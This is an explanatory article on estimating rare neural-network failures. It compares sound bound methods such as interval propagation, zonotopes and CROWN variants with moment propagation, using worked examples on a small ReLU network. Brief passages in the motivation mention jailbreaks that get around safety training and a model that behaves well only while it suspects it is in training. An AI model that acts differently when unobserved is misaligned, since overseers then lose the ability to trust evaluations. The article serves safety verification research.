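# Sound bounds and accurate estimates when propagating distributions through neural networks

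## The problem of rare failures and two ways to reason about all inputs at once

Propagating a distribution through a neural network means using the network's weights to calculate what its outputs look like across a range of inputs, without running the network on each one. The calculation starts with a description of the inputs, such as a box that contains them or a mean and a variance, and updates it layer by layer until it describes the outputs. One broad approach, which includes interval methods and their relatives, gives bounds that are always correct but often too wide to use. The other, moment methods, gives estimates that are often close, but without a guarantee for the particular network being studied. The difference matters in AI safety because some of the behavior people most want to rule out is too rare to find with any practical amount of testing.

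### Networks, and one small enough to solve by hand

The simplest neural networks alternate two operations. The first multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, which training adjusts. Each entry of the new list is a weighted sum of the old entries, usually plus a constant called a bias. The second operation applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry separately. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one such weighted sum together with its ReLU. Neurons that take the same list as input form a layer. The number of neurons in a layer is its width, and the number of layers is the network's depth. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

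A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a network in which every neuron takes in all the outputs of the previous layer. With two hidden layers and no biases, it computes M(x) = W3 · ReLU(W2 · ReLU(W1 · x)). *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for any number of layers. Language models contain MLP blocks along with other parts.

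The matrices are the easy part. The mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, so averages pass through a matrix exactly. They do not pass through a ReLU that way, and a very small network is enough to show it. Let the inputs x1 and x2 be independent and uniform on [-1, 1], and let s = x1 + x2. One hidden layer holds two neurons, ReLU(s) and ReLU(s - 1), and the output is their difference:

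y = ReLU(s) - ReLU(s - 1)

When s is below 0, both neurons output zero, so y = 0. When s is between 0 and 1, only the first neuron is active, so y = s. When s is above 1, both are active, so y = s - (s - 1) = 1. The output therefore lies in [0, 1] and takes every value in that range.

Everything else about y follows from the distribution of s, whose density is a triangle, (2 - |s|)/4 on [-2, 2]. The inputs that give y = 1 are those where x1 + x2 is at least 1. They form a right triangle of area 1/2 in a corner of the input square, which has area 4, so the probability is 1/8. The mean of y is the integral of s(2 - s)/4 from 0 to 1, which is 1/6, plus 1/8 from the corner. The total is 7/24, about 0.292. The same steps give 5/48 + 1/8 = 11/48 for the mean of y², and subtracting the squared mean of y leaves a variance of 83/576, about 0.144.

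When the network receives its average input, x1 = x2 = 0, it outputs 0, not 0.292. Any method that carries only averages through the layers will make this mistake, and most of the work in the field aims to handle the bend in the ReLU better.

### Whether it can happen and how often it happens

Some questions are about a set of inputs, such as whether y ever exceeds 1 when both inputs lie between -1 and 1. It does not. Others require a distribution over that set, such as how often y equals 1. If the inputs are uniform over the square, the probability is 1/8.

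If no input in the set can cause an event, the event has probability zero under every distribution on that set. Showing that some input can cause it doesn't determine its probability, which may still be zero. For example, the sum s can reach 2, but only when both inputs are exactly 1, and that has probability zero under the uniform distribution.

Researchers first used formal verification, which proves properties of systems, to answer a yes-or-no question about deep networks: whether a property holds for every input. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes checking instead how often the property holds under a given input distribution. Webb (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, had already made the practical case for this change. If even one bad input exists, a verifier can report only that the network fails, whether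 bad inputs fill half the space or a tiny fraction of it. A violation rate distinguishes these cases. However, when Webb's sampling method finds no violation, its conclusion is only statistical.

Guarantees are possible when reasoning about distributions, not only sets. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute a guaranteed range for the probability that something happens, at least for networks that their method can handle. However, *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that probabilistic guarantees are difficult to integrate into reasoning about larger systems, particularly those that mix AI with traditional software.

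### Why sampling runs out

The usual way to answer a question about a distribution is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws random inputs, runs the network on each and averages the results. It is hard to improve on for typical quantities. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs, whatever the size of the network, and 10,000 runs of the small network would estimate its mean output to within about 0.004.

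Suppose a network fails rarely, with probability p on each input, and a tester runs it on N independent inputs. The chance that all N runs pass is (1 - p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives p ≈ 3/N. So after N runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/N, and the data don't justify a lower limit. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented it to surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no complications.

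So a thousand clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of three in a thousand. Lowering that limit to one in a billion takes three billion clean runs. A tester who does only one billion runs has a 37% chance of never seeing a behavior that occurs once in a billion runs. Estimating its rate to within about 10% takes around a hundred failures, which here means a hundred billion runs.

The lower end of the interval is no more informative. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applied the standard exact confidence interval for proportions to a language model's answers to a single prompt. It found four harmful answers at one setting, but none at a setting that made the model's word choice less random, where the lower limit was zero. A sample with no harmful answers cannot distinguish a model that never gives them from one that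 occasionally does, or show which of two very safe models is safer. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that the sample average will almost always be zero whether the probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20.

### Why one in a billion can still matter

The simplest reason rare failures matter is that models receive so many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. On average, that model gives one harmful answer a day. Real volumes are far larger. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, and OpenAI's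 *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. At the 2025 volume, a behavior with a one-in-a-billion chance per message would occur two or three times a day on average.

Test sets are nowhere near that size. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety evaluations usually use hundreds to thousands of queries. Angell and colleagues measured how much such a test can miss when it takes one answer per question. They gave five small, safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests. When the researchers took one answer per request, generated by always choosing the most likely next word, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Some of the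 answers counted as harmful may be errors by the automatic judge, which had 10,000 chances per request to be wrong, but it would take many such errors to account for the whole gap.

Rare failures can also become common when the input distribution changes, because a failure rate depends on both the network and the distribution. In the small network, y equals 1 with probability 1/8. With the same weights, the probability rises to 1/2 if the inputs come uniformly from [0, 1], and to 1 if they come from [1/2, 1]. Wu and Hilton give this as the main reason to care about very small probabilities, because conditions in use can make a rare input common, and people do so on purpose with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit where much of the work on estimating rare failures has taken place, adds in its *Estimating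 Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that users who search for bad inputs may spend more on the search than the developer's own testers did. The center also worries about a model that behaves well only while it suspects that it is in training.

### The question stated formally

The usual formal statement has three ingredients. M is the model, and M(x) is its output on input x. D is a distribution over inputs. C is a catastrophe detector, a function that takes an output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The quantity of interest is

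p = P(C(M(x)) = 1), where x comes from D.

Wu and Hilton use the term "low probability estimation" for the task of estimating p efficiently when it is too small for sampling. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the formula covers this if the random choices are counted as part of x. Nazeri et al. and Angell et al. hold the prompt fixed and study only the randomness in word choice.

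If C is a neural network, then M followed by C is a larger network with a single output, 0 or 1, and a method that propagates distributions can treat the two as one network. For the small network, if C returns 1 when y = 1, then p = 1/8.

The statement depends on two large unstated assumptions. The first is that a usable C exists. The Alignment Research Center wants a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching every real catastrophe and that a useful model can almost never trigger, but it says it does not currently know how to build one. The second is that a probability under D is informative even if conditions later change. A listener questioned this during *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk by Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the center. Hilton answered that the tester picks D and can make it broad. Someone who cannot write one convincing news article from the future can randomize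 the names and details so that some article in the distribution would convince the model. An estimate of p would then show a danger that no single test input had triggered. Hilton was not sure that this fully answered the objection, and it doesn't quite, because D must still include some inputs that cause the failure.

### What kind of answer would help

In an example from the Alignment Research Center, the detector flags an output only if the output is too large in 20 particular directions at once. For each direction, the model has a feature that is active on 1% of inputs and makes the output large in that direction. The center treats the 20 features as independent and estimates the chance of catastrophe at (1/100)^20, or 10^-40, which is far too small to measure by sampling.

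But the estimate of 10^-40 assumes that the 20 features are independent. If they always switch on together, the true probability is 1/100. That is also the lowest upper limit anyone can prove from the individual rates alone, because the features cannot all be on more often than any one of them is. The same facts about the model therefore support both an estimate of 10^-40 and a guaranteed limit of 10^-2, and a developer deciding whether to release the model would want to know which to use.

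The limit of 1/100 is a sound bound, meaning a computed range or upper limit that is guaranteed to contain the true value for the given network and inputs. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. For example, it is sound to say that y lies between -10 and 10 in the small network, or that any probability is at most 1. A sound bound much wider than the true range is called loose, and looseness is the usual complaint against sound methods.

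An accurate estimate is usually close to the true value, but it isn't guaranteed to be close in any particular case. A method is unsound if its answer can be wrong in the direction that matters, without warning. Sampling is unsound in this sense. Someone who runs the small network ten times and never sees y = 1 may conclude that it never happens, but ten runs miss it about 26% of the time. A confidence limit such as 3/N allows for this risk, but it too holds only at its stated confidence level.

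Whether an upper or a lower limit is more useful depends on whether one is more worried about missed dangers or false alarms. A sound upper limit on p cannot miss a danger that C would detect, but a loose one will raise false alarms about safe models. A sound lower limit, which Nazeri and colleagues compute, cannot raise a false alarm but can miss a danger. If it is above zero, it proves that the harmful output can occur, but if it is zero, it proves nothing. An estimate can err in either direction. Jones and colleagues consider underestimates the dangerous ones because they give developers a false sense of security.

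An average-case guarantee is weaker than a sound bound but stronger than an estimate with no guarantee. It is a proved limit on the error averaged over randomly drawn networks. Wu and colleagues prove one for MLPs with random weights and polynomial activation functions. Their method estimates the mean output with an average squared error below a chosen tolerance, up to a constant factor. At most one such network in a hundred can therefore have a squared error more than a hundred times the average. The theorem does not identify which networks have these large errors, and it does not cover trained networks.

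## How sound bounds are computed

Sound bounds on neural networks come from a technique for checking ordinary computer programs. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, which proves facts about every possible run of a program without running it. The analysis replaces exact values with a simple description that covers all of them, then applies the program's steps to that description. For example, a program that squares a number and adds one always returns a positive number, because a square is never negative and adding one makes it positive.

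The description usually covers some values that never occur. These values cause false alarms, which are warnings about violations that do not happen in any run of the program. According to Patrick Cousot's overview page, *Abstract Interpretation*, no tool for programs in general can always finish, catch every violation and avoid all false alarms. This limit does not apply to a standard neural network, because it performs a fixed number of steps. Exact answers are possible for ReLU networks, but they can require a great deal of computation.

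### Why sound layers make a sound network

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied abstract interpretation to image classifiers. One test was whether a network would still classify a picture of a handwritten 8 correctly if each of its 84 bright pixels became brighter by its own amount. At standard computer precision, there are more than 10^1154 such pictures. By passing a single shape through the network, AI2 proved that it classifies all of them as an 8.

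Let a be a shape and γ(a) the set of points inside it. For each layer f, the analysis needs a rule f# that turns a shape around the layer's inputs into a shape around its outputs. The rule is sound if f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)) for every shape a, which means that no output escapes the new shape. For two layers this gives

f2(f1(γ(a))) ⊆ f2(γ(f1#(a))) ⊆ γ(f2#(f1#(a)))

The first step holds because f1# is sound and because giving f2 a larger set of inputs cannot remove any outputs. The second holds because f2# is sound. The same argument works for any number of layers, so a designer needs to prove soundness only once for each type of layer. However, the argument doesn't limit how large the shapes can grow, and any excess from one layer becomes part of the input to the next.

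Shapes that fit more tightly include fewer extra points but take longer to compute with. Gehr and colleagues illustrate this with the points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them contains nine points with whole-number coordinates. A zonotope, a symmetric shape whose opposite sides are parallel, can enclose them while containing only seven such points, and a general polyhedron only five. If a layer computes 2x1 - x2, the lowest value is -1 on the four original points, -3 on the box, -2 on the zonotope and -1 on the polyhedron. The box is therefore too loose to prove that the result never falls below -2 on the original points.

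These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a proven guarantee can fail for the program that actually runs (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026, *TORCHLEAN*). Earlier researchers have used rounding errors to refute claims of robustness. A verifier may also analyze an exported copy of a network that differs slightly from the original. TorchLean addresses both problems by checking bounds in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with an explicit model of rounding and one shared definition of the network.

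### One interval per neuron

Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses boxes, so it keeps one lower limit l and one upper limit u for each neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, rewrite the limits as a center μ = (l + u)/2 and a radius r = (u - l)/2. A layer with weights W and biases b then gives

new center = Wμ + b

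new radius = |W|r

where |W| is the matrix W with all minus signs removed. A negative weight swaps which end of an input's interval gives the larger result, but it adds just as much width as a positive one. The new limits are the center minus the radius and the center plus the radius. Since ReLU never decreases as its input grows, applying it to both limits gives the limits of its output.

In the small network, y = ReLU(s) - ReLU(s - 1) with s = x1 + x2, and both inputs have center 0 and radius 1. Before the ReLUs, the two neurons have centers 0 and -1, and both have radius 1 + 1 = 2. So s lies in [-2, 2] and s - 1 lies in [-3, 1]. Applying ReLU to the ends of each interval gives [0, 2] and [0, 1]. The output has center 1 - 0.5 = 0.5 and radius 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so IBP returns [-1, 2]. The true range is [0, 1].

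Every interval before the subtraction was exact. An output of 2 is impossible because the first neuron equals 2 only when s = 2, while the second equals 0 only when s is at most 1. An output of -1 is impossible for a similar reason. But the intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same s, so IBP has to allow for both outputs.

This is known as the dependency problem, and how a formula is written can make it better or worse. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) gives an example in which the goal is to prove that a measure of a control system's stability never rises above zero. Interval arithmetic on the usual formula gives [-5.75, 1.5]. Factoring out a variable that appears in several terms doesn't change the formula's value for any input, but it narrows the interval to [-5, 0], which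 completes the proof.

Gowal and colleagues use a similar trick in the last layer of a classifier, where the goal is usually to check whether the output for the right class always exceeds the output for another class. Bounding the two outputs separately ignores what they have in common, so they first subtract one output's weights from the other's and then bound the difference. Suppose one output is the sum of the two neurons above and the other is the first neuron alone. Separate bounds of [0, 3] and [0, 2] give a range of [-2, 3] for the difference. Subtracting the weights first leaves only the second neuron, which lies in [0, 1].

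The choice of input set can also discard dependence before the first layer. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, verify a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. An imperfect receiver rotates all the symbols by the same unknown angle, but a box around the symbols allows each one a different rotation. When the researchers gave the verifier the shared rotation directly, the median bound on the reconstruction error fell by up to 41%.

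IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so it can handle almost any network that people can run. Its main limitation is loose bounds, which Le and colleagues note often become too wide to be informative in deep networks. Gowal and colleagues avoided this by training networks for which IBP gives tight bounds, but that does not help with a network already trained in the ordinary way.

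### Zonotopes

Zonotopes track dependencies between neurons by describing each neuron as a center plus multiples of noise terms, which different neurons can share. Each noise term can take any value between -1 and 1. In the small network, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so the two neurons receive e1 + e2 and e1 + e2 - 1. Multiplying by a weight matrix loses no precision, because a weighted sum of such expressions has the same form. Without the ReLUs, the output would be (e1 + e2) - (e1 + e2 - 1), for which a zonotope gives exactly 1 and IBP gives [-3, 5].

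The ReLUs are harder. If a neuron's input is always positive or always negative, ReLU either leaves it unchanged or returns zero, and both are easy to handle. A neuron is unstable if its input can have either sign. One can then enclose ReLU(z) between two parallel lines with slope λ = u/(u - l):

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z - l)

The zonotope uses the line halfway between them and adds a new noise term to cover the gap. For the first neuron, where l = -2 and u = 2, the lines are s/2 and s/2 + 1. For the second, where l = -3 and u = 1, they are (s - 1)/4 and (s + 2)/4. Subtracting gives s/4 - 1/2 ≤ y ≤ s/4 + 5/4. Since s lies between -2 and 2, y lies in [-1, 1.75]. The upper limit is tighter than IBP's, but the lower limit is the same.

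Each unstable neuron adds a noise term that may appear in the expression for every later neuron, so the amount of computation grows with the number of neurons multiplied by the number of unstable ones. This is still manageable for fairly large image classifiers. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues built DeepZ, a zonotope verifier that also handles smooth activation functions and accounts for rounding. They report a verification accuracy of 97% on a network with 88,500 hidden neurons when every pixel could change by up to 0.1, with an average running time of 133 seconds.

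At an unstable neuron, AI2 instead cuts the shape in two where the neuron's input is zero, applies the ReLU to each part and then encloses both results in one shape. It can also keep several shapes for longer, which is more precise. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) works through an example in which two zonotopes can prove a property of a network that neither one zonotope nor intervals can prove. The number of shapes could double at each unstable neuron, so AI2 sets a limit and merges shapes whose centers are close together when the number exceeds it.

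### Lines above and below each neuron

The two lines around a ReLU do not have to be parallel. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) uses this freedom in a method called CROWN, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues use it in DeepPoly (2019). Both methods use a relaxation, which replaces a nonlinear function with simpler limits above and below it. For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is still λ(z - l), but the lower line can be αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. CROWN chooses the lines separately for each neuron and has versions for curved functions such as tanh and the sigmoid.

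Both methods then work backward from the output. To find an upper limit, they replace each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. This gives a weighted sum of values from the layer before, and they repeat the step until only the network's inputs remain. The limits on the inputs enter at the very end, after shared terms have had a chance to cancel. For the small network,

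y ≤ s/2 + 1 - α(s - 1) = (1/2 - α)s + 1 + α

DeepPoly chooses whichever of α = 0 and α = 1 leaves the smaller area between the lines. For the second neuron, the area is 2 if α = 0 and 6 if α = 1, so it chooses 0. The upper limit on y is then 2 and, with a slope of 0 for the first neuron, the lower limit is -1, both the same as IBP's. Choosing α = 1 would have given an upper limit of 3. So a more sophisticated method that picks its lines one neuron at a time, without regard to the output, can merely match IBP on a particular network, or even do worse.

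The lines for a neuron depend on the limits of its input, so the backward calculation has to start again for every hidden layer. With L layers of n neurons, this takes on the order of L²n³ multiplications, compared with Ln² for IBP. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, that is several thousand times as many. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very quickly, so the method is practical for much larger networks than one might expect from these counts.

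### Better slopes

Every α from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, so a program can safely search for the α that gives the tightest one. *Fast and Complete* (2020) does this with a method called α-CROWN, which repeatedly adjusts the slopes in the direction that tightens the bound. In the small network, the best upper limit comes from α = 1/2, where the terms in s cancel and leave y ≤ 1.5. The lower limit is y ≥ (α - 1/4)s - 1/2, where α is now the slope for the first neuron. The best α here is 1/4, which gives y ≥ -0.5. The bounds on y have narrowed to [-0.5, 1.5].

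Each adjustment requires another backward calculation, so twenty adjustments take about twenty times as much computation as one pass of CROWN. Stopping early gives looser bounds, but they are still sound.

No choice of slope brings the upper limit below 1.5. When s = 1, the upper line allows the first neuron to be as high as 1.5, although its true value is 1, and the second neuron is 0. A standard alternative is to use both lower lines, 0 and z, at once, so that the three lines form a triangle around the ReLU, and to give the problem to a linear programming solver, which also gives 1.5. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2021) proves that the best slopes always match the solver's answer if the limits on the hidden neurons are fixed. Searching for slopes is usually much faster, because linear programming solvers do not run well on GPUs. The search can also tighten the limits on the hidden neurons,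 and it can then give a tighter upper limit than the solver.

Tightening the bounds further requires considering several neurons together. In the small network, the two neurons' outputs never differ by more than 1, and a relaxation of the pair can include this limit directly. Finding such joint limits in a large network takes a lot of computation because there are many possible groups of neurons. Semidefinite relaxations, which keep limits on products of neurons, can also be tighter. Wang and colleagues note that one such method takes two to three hours on a GPU to check a single property of a small image classifier.

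### Splitting into cases

Splitting the problem into cases can remove the remaining looseness. The simplest way is to cut the input set into smaller boxes, bound each one and take the worst result. Cutting each input of the small network into 40 equal parts and applying IBP to the resulting 1,600 squares lowers the upper limit to 1.1. This works when there are few inputs. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes how the verifier RefineZono proved a difficult property of a five-input network for avoiding aircraft collisions after splitting the input set into 6,300 regions. But cutting each pixel of a 28-by-28 image in half would produce 2^784 boxes.

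Branch and bound usually splits on neurons instead. It picks an unstable neuron and handles the inputs that make it active separately from those that make it inactive. In each case, the neuron's ReLU is exactly linear. If the bounds for a case are still not tight enough, the program splits that case again on another neuron.

For the small network, splitting on the second neuron means splitting at s = 1. When s ≤ 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so y equals the output of the first. But CROWN cannot use the condition s ≤ 1. It still lets the inputs range over the whole square, so its upper limit is 2, which is worse than the 1.5 obtained before the split.

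Wang and colleagues' method, β-CROWN, solves this by adding a multiple of the condition to the bound. Since 1 - s is never negative in this case, adding β(1 - s) to an upper limit keeps it sound for any β ≥ 0. The first step is to improve the upper limit on s:

s ≤ s + β(1 - s)

With β = 1, the right side is always 1, so the upper limit on s is now 1 instead of 2. The line above the first neuron becomes (s + 2)/3, and

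y ≤ (s + 2)/3 + β(1 - s)

which equals 1 for every s when β = 1/3. The lower limit is 0, because the output of a ReLU is never negative. In the other case, where s ≥ 1, the same method raises the lower limit on s to 1. Both neurons are then always active, and y = s - (s - 1) = 1. The two cases together give [0, 1], which is exact.

The multipliers also show when a case is impossible. The first neuron is inactive only if s ≤ 0, and the second is active only if s ≥ 1, so no input can satisfy both conditions. CROWN would still give an upper bound of 3 on y for this case. With β-CROWN, larger multipliers lower this bound without limit, which shows that the case is empty and needs no further work.

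A network with k unstable neurons can have up to 2^k cases, or about 10^15 when k is 50. In practice, most never need to be examined individually, and the speed of the bounding method matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 properties of a small network that classifies color photographs, with a limit of one hour per property. An older method based on linear programming examined an average of about 1,000 cases in 2,368 seconds and ran out of time on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN examined an average of 208,000 cases in 118 seconds and ran out of time on 3%.

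Even so, it can fail on quite small networks. One network that Wang and colleagues tested classifies handwritten digits and has eight layers of 100 neurons. β-CROWN proved that 62% of the test images were safe from small changes. A search for harmful changes found none for 82% of the images, so a fifth of the images had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

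A verifier is incomplete if it can fail to prove a true property no matter how long it runs. IBP, zonotopes and linear relaxations are incomplete without splitting. Given enough time, a complete verifier always either proves the property or finds an input that violates it. For the small network, each method's bounds determine which limits it can prove.

| Method | Bounds on y | y ≤ 1.8 | y ≤ 1.6 | y ≤ 1 |
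|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | [-1, 2] | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Zonotope | [-1, 1.75] | proved | unknown | unknown |
| DeepPoly | [-1, 2] | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| α-CROWN | [-0.5, 1.5] | proved | proved | unknown |
| β-CROWN, one split | [0, 1] | proved | proved | proved |

All three properties are true. An incomplete method has to return "unknown" when its bounds are too loose, and this should not lower anyone's confidence in the network. For the false property y ≤ 0.9, the incomplete methods would also return "unknown", while a complete verifier would eventually find a counterexample such as x1 = x2 = 1.

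β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because there are only finitely many combinations of active and inactive neurons. Other complete verifiers hand the same combinations to general-purpose solvers for logic or integer programming. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, note that complete verifiers take exponential time in the worst case and that the best current ones use relaxations to speed up the search. The exact problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that difficult properties often remain out of reach on a reasonable computing budget, despite considerable progress.

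If a complete verifier runs out of time, the worst bound among its remaining cases is still a sound bound for the whole problem, and it is often much tighter than the bound before splitting.

### Softmax and attention

Language models contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The main one is attention, which combines information from different tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. George and colleagues write it as

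softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V

The model computes the matrices Q, K and V from the same tokens. Multiplying Q by K gives each pair of tokens a score. The constant d sets the scale of the scores, and M removes pairs that the model should ignore. Softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights determine how much of each row of V the token receives.

The first difficulty is that attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies them by fixed weights. If an entry of Q and an entry of K both equal the same unknown number t between -1 and 1, their product t² lies in [0, 1], but interval multiplication gives [-1, 1]. Products also have linear bounds, but these can be loose. For example, qk ≥ -q - k - 1 for any q and k between -1 and 1. When q and k are both zero, this lower bound is -1, although the product is 0.

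Softmax adds another dependency problem, because each score appears in both the numerator and the denominator of its own weight. With two scores a and b, the first weight is e^a/(e^a + e^b). If both scores lie in [-1, 1], interval arithmetic on this formula gives a weight between 0.07 and 3.69, although a weight can never exceed 1. Rewriting the formula as 1/(1 + e^(b - a)) gives the exact range, 0.12 to 0.88. The two weights must also add up to 1, but separate intervals don't enforce this. If both tokens carry the value 1, the weighted average is always 1, but the intervals allow anything from 0.24 to 1.76.

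These errors feed into later layers, and there are many of them. With 1,000 tokens, a single attention calculation can involve a million scores, and a language model performs many such calculations in every layer. Branch and bound is also less effective here. A ReLU neuron is exactly linear once the program has decided whether it is active, but products and exponentials remain curved however finely the program divides their inputs. More splitting narrows the bounds but generally cannot make them exact in a finite number of steps.

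## How moments and cumulants are propagated

Moment propagation carries a few summary numbers through the network, typically the mean and variance of each neuron, rather than a set of possible values. At every layer it replaces the true distribution with a simpler one, usually a Gaussian, that has the same summary numbers. This keeps the calculation manageable, but the results are estimates rather than bounds, because the Gaussian may give some probability to values that never occur and too little to values that do.

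### One neuron with a Gaussian input

Suppose the input z to a ReLU is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let α = μ/σ. Write φ(t) = e^(-t²/2)/√(2π) for the density of the standard Gaussian and Φ(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. Then the output of the ReLU has

mean = μΦ(α) + σφ(α)

mean square = (μ² + σ²)Φ(α) + μσφ(α)

and its variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean.

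The first formula follows from substituting z = μ + σt and integrating against the density φ(t) over t > -α, where the ReLU is active. The μ part contributes μΦ(α), because Φ(α) is the probability that the neuron is active. The σt part contributes σφ(α), because tφ(t) is the derivative of -φ(t). *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) credits Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton (1999) with the first use of this formula for neural networks.

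If μ is several standard deviations above zero, the ReLU hardly ever changes its input, and the formulas return almost exactly μ and σ². If μ is several standard deviations below zero, they return almost exactly zero for both. In between, the bend in the ReLU affects both the mean and the variance. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, whereas running the neuron on its mean input would give 0. *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (Shekhovtsov, Flach and Busta, 2018) therefore describes an ordinary run of a network as a method that propagates only the means.

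### Variances without covariances

In a network, z is a weighted sum of many neurons from the layer before. Its variance depends on how those neurons vary together, as well as on their individual variances:

Var(z) = sum over all i and j of w_i w_j Cov(x_i, x_j)

The simplest methods keep only the terms with i = j, which are the variances multiplied by the squared weights. *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* (Gast and Roth, 2018) does this by treating the neurons in each layer as independent Gaussians. Statisticians call the general approach assumed density filtering, because it approximates the distribution with one of an assumed form after every step. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) uses it to find the parts of an input that matter most to a classifier's decision, and offers versions with and without covariances.

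Leaving out the covariances is harmless if the neurons are uncorrelated. Shekhovtsov and colleagues point out that this happens when the weight vectors of the preceding layer are orthogonal, and that high-dimensional random vectors nearly are. The assumption that neurons are uncorrelated is therefore plausible for an untrained network, but training can make the weights depend on one another, which makes the assumption much less safe.

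Treating neurons as independent can underestimate the output variance by an arbitrarily large factor. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives an example in which m neurons all copy the same standard Gaussian input and the output is their average. The output equals the input, so its variance is 1. A method that assumes independence returns 1/m, because the variations of independent neurons would partly cancel in the average.

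### Adding the covariances

Covariance is easy to propagate through the linear part of a layer. If the inputs have covariance matrix Σ and the layer has weight matrix W, the weighted sums have covariance matrix WΣWᵀ, whatever the distribution of the inputs. Computing this takes on the order of n³ multiplications for a layer of n neurons, compared with n² for running the layer on a single input.

The ReLU is harder, because its effect on a covariance depends on two means, two variances and the covariance between the inputs. Wright and colleagues solved this with an infinite series. For two Gaussian inputs z_i and z_j and an activation function f,

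Cov(f(z_i), f(z_j)) = Σ (1/k!) c_k,i c_k,j Cov(z_i, z_j)^k

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The coefficient c_k,i is the k-th derivative of the mean of f(z_i) with respect to the mean of z_i. For a ReLU, the first coefficient is Φ(α), the probability that the neuron is active. The first term of the series therefore multiplies the original covariance by the probabilities that each neuron is active, and the later terms correct for the bend.

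A program can compute only finitely many terms of the series. Wright and colleagues measured the resulting error on pairs of Gaussians with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, varying both means from -5 to 5. The largest error in the covariance was about 0.02 with one term and below 0.0004 with four.

Kuang and Lin remove this error by finding closed formulas for the ReLU and four other activation functions. They also handle residual layers, which are standard in large networks and add a layer's input to its output. Computing the variance of this sum requires the covariance between a neuron's input and its output. For example, if x is a standard Gaussian, then x and ReLU(x) have variances 1 and 0.341 and a covariance of 0.5, so x + ReLU(x) has variance 1 + 0.341 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.341. Ignoring the covariance would give 1.341. The method does not apply to softmax, and therefore not to attention, which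 Kuang and Lin describe as an open problem.

"Exact" in the paper's title refers to the formulas for a Gaussian input. If the original input is Gaussian, the first layer's weighted sums are Gaussian too, and the output mean and covariance of a network with one hidden layer are exact. After the first ReLU, the distribution is no longer Gaussian, but the method still treats the next layer's weighted sums as Gaussian. From then on, its formulas give exact moments for a distribution slightly different from the true one.

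*A Complete Characterisation of ReLU-Invariant Distributions* (Macdonald and Wäldchen, 2021) proves that we cannot avoid this by choosing a family of distributions that ReLU layers always map back into itself, because no usable family of this kind exists. ReLU layers can bend almost any distribution into a chain of any number of straight segments. With enough segments, describing their lengths takes more numbers than the family has parameters. The only exceptions are networks with one neuron per layer, distributions on finitely many points (which amount to sampling), and families whose parameters behave too erratically to compute with.

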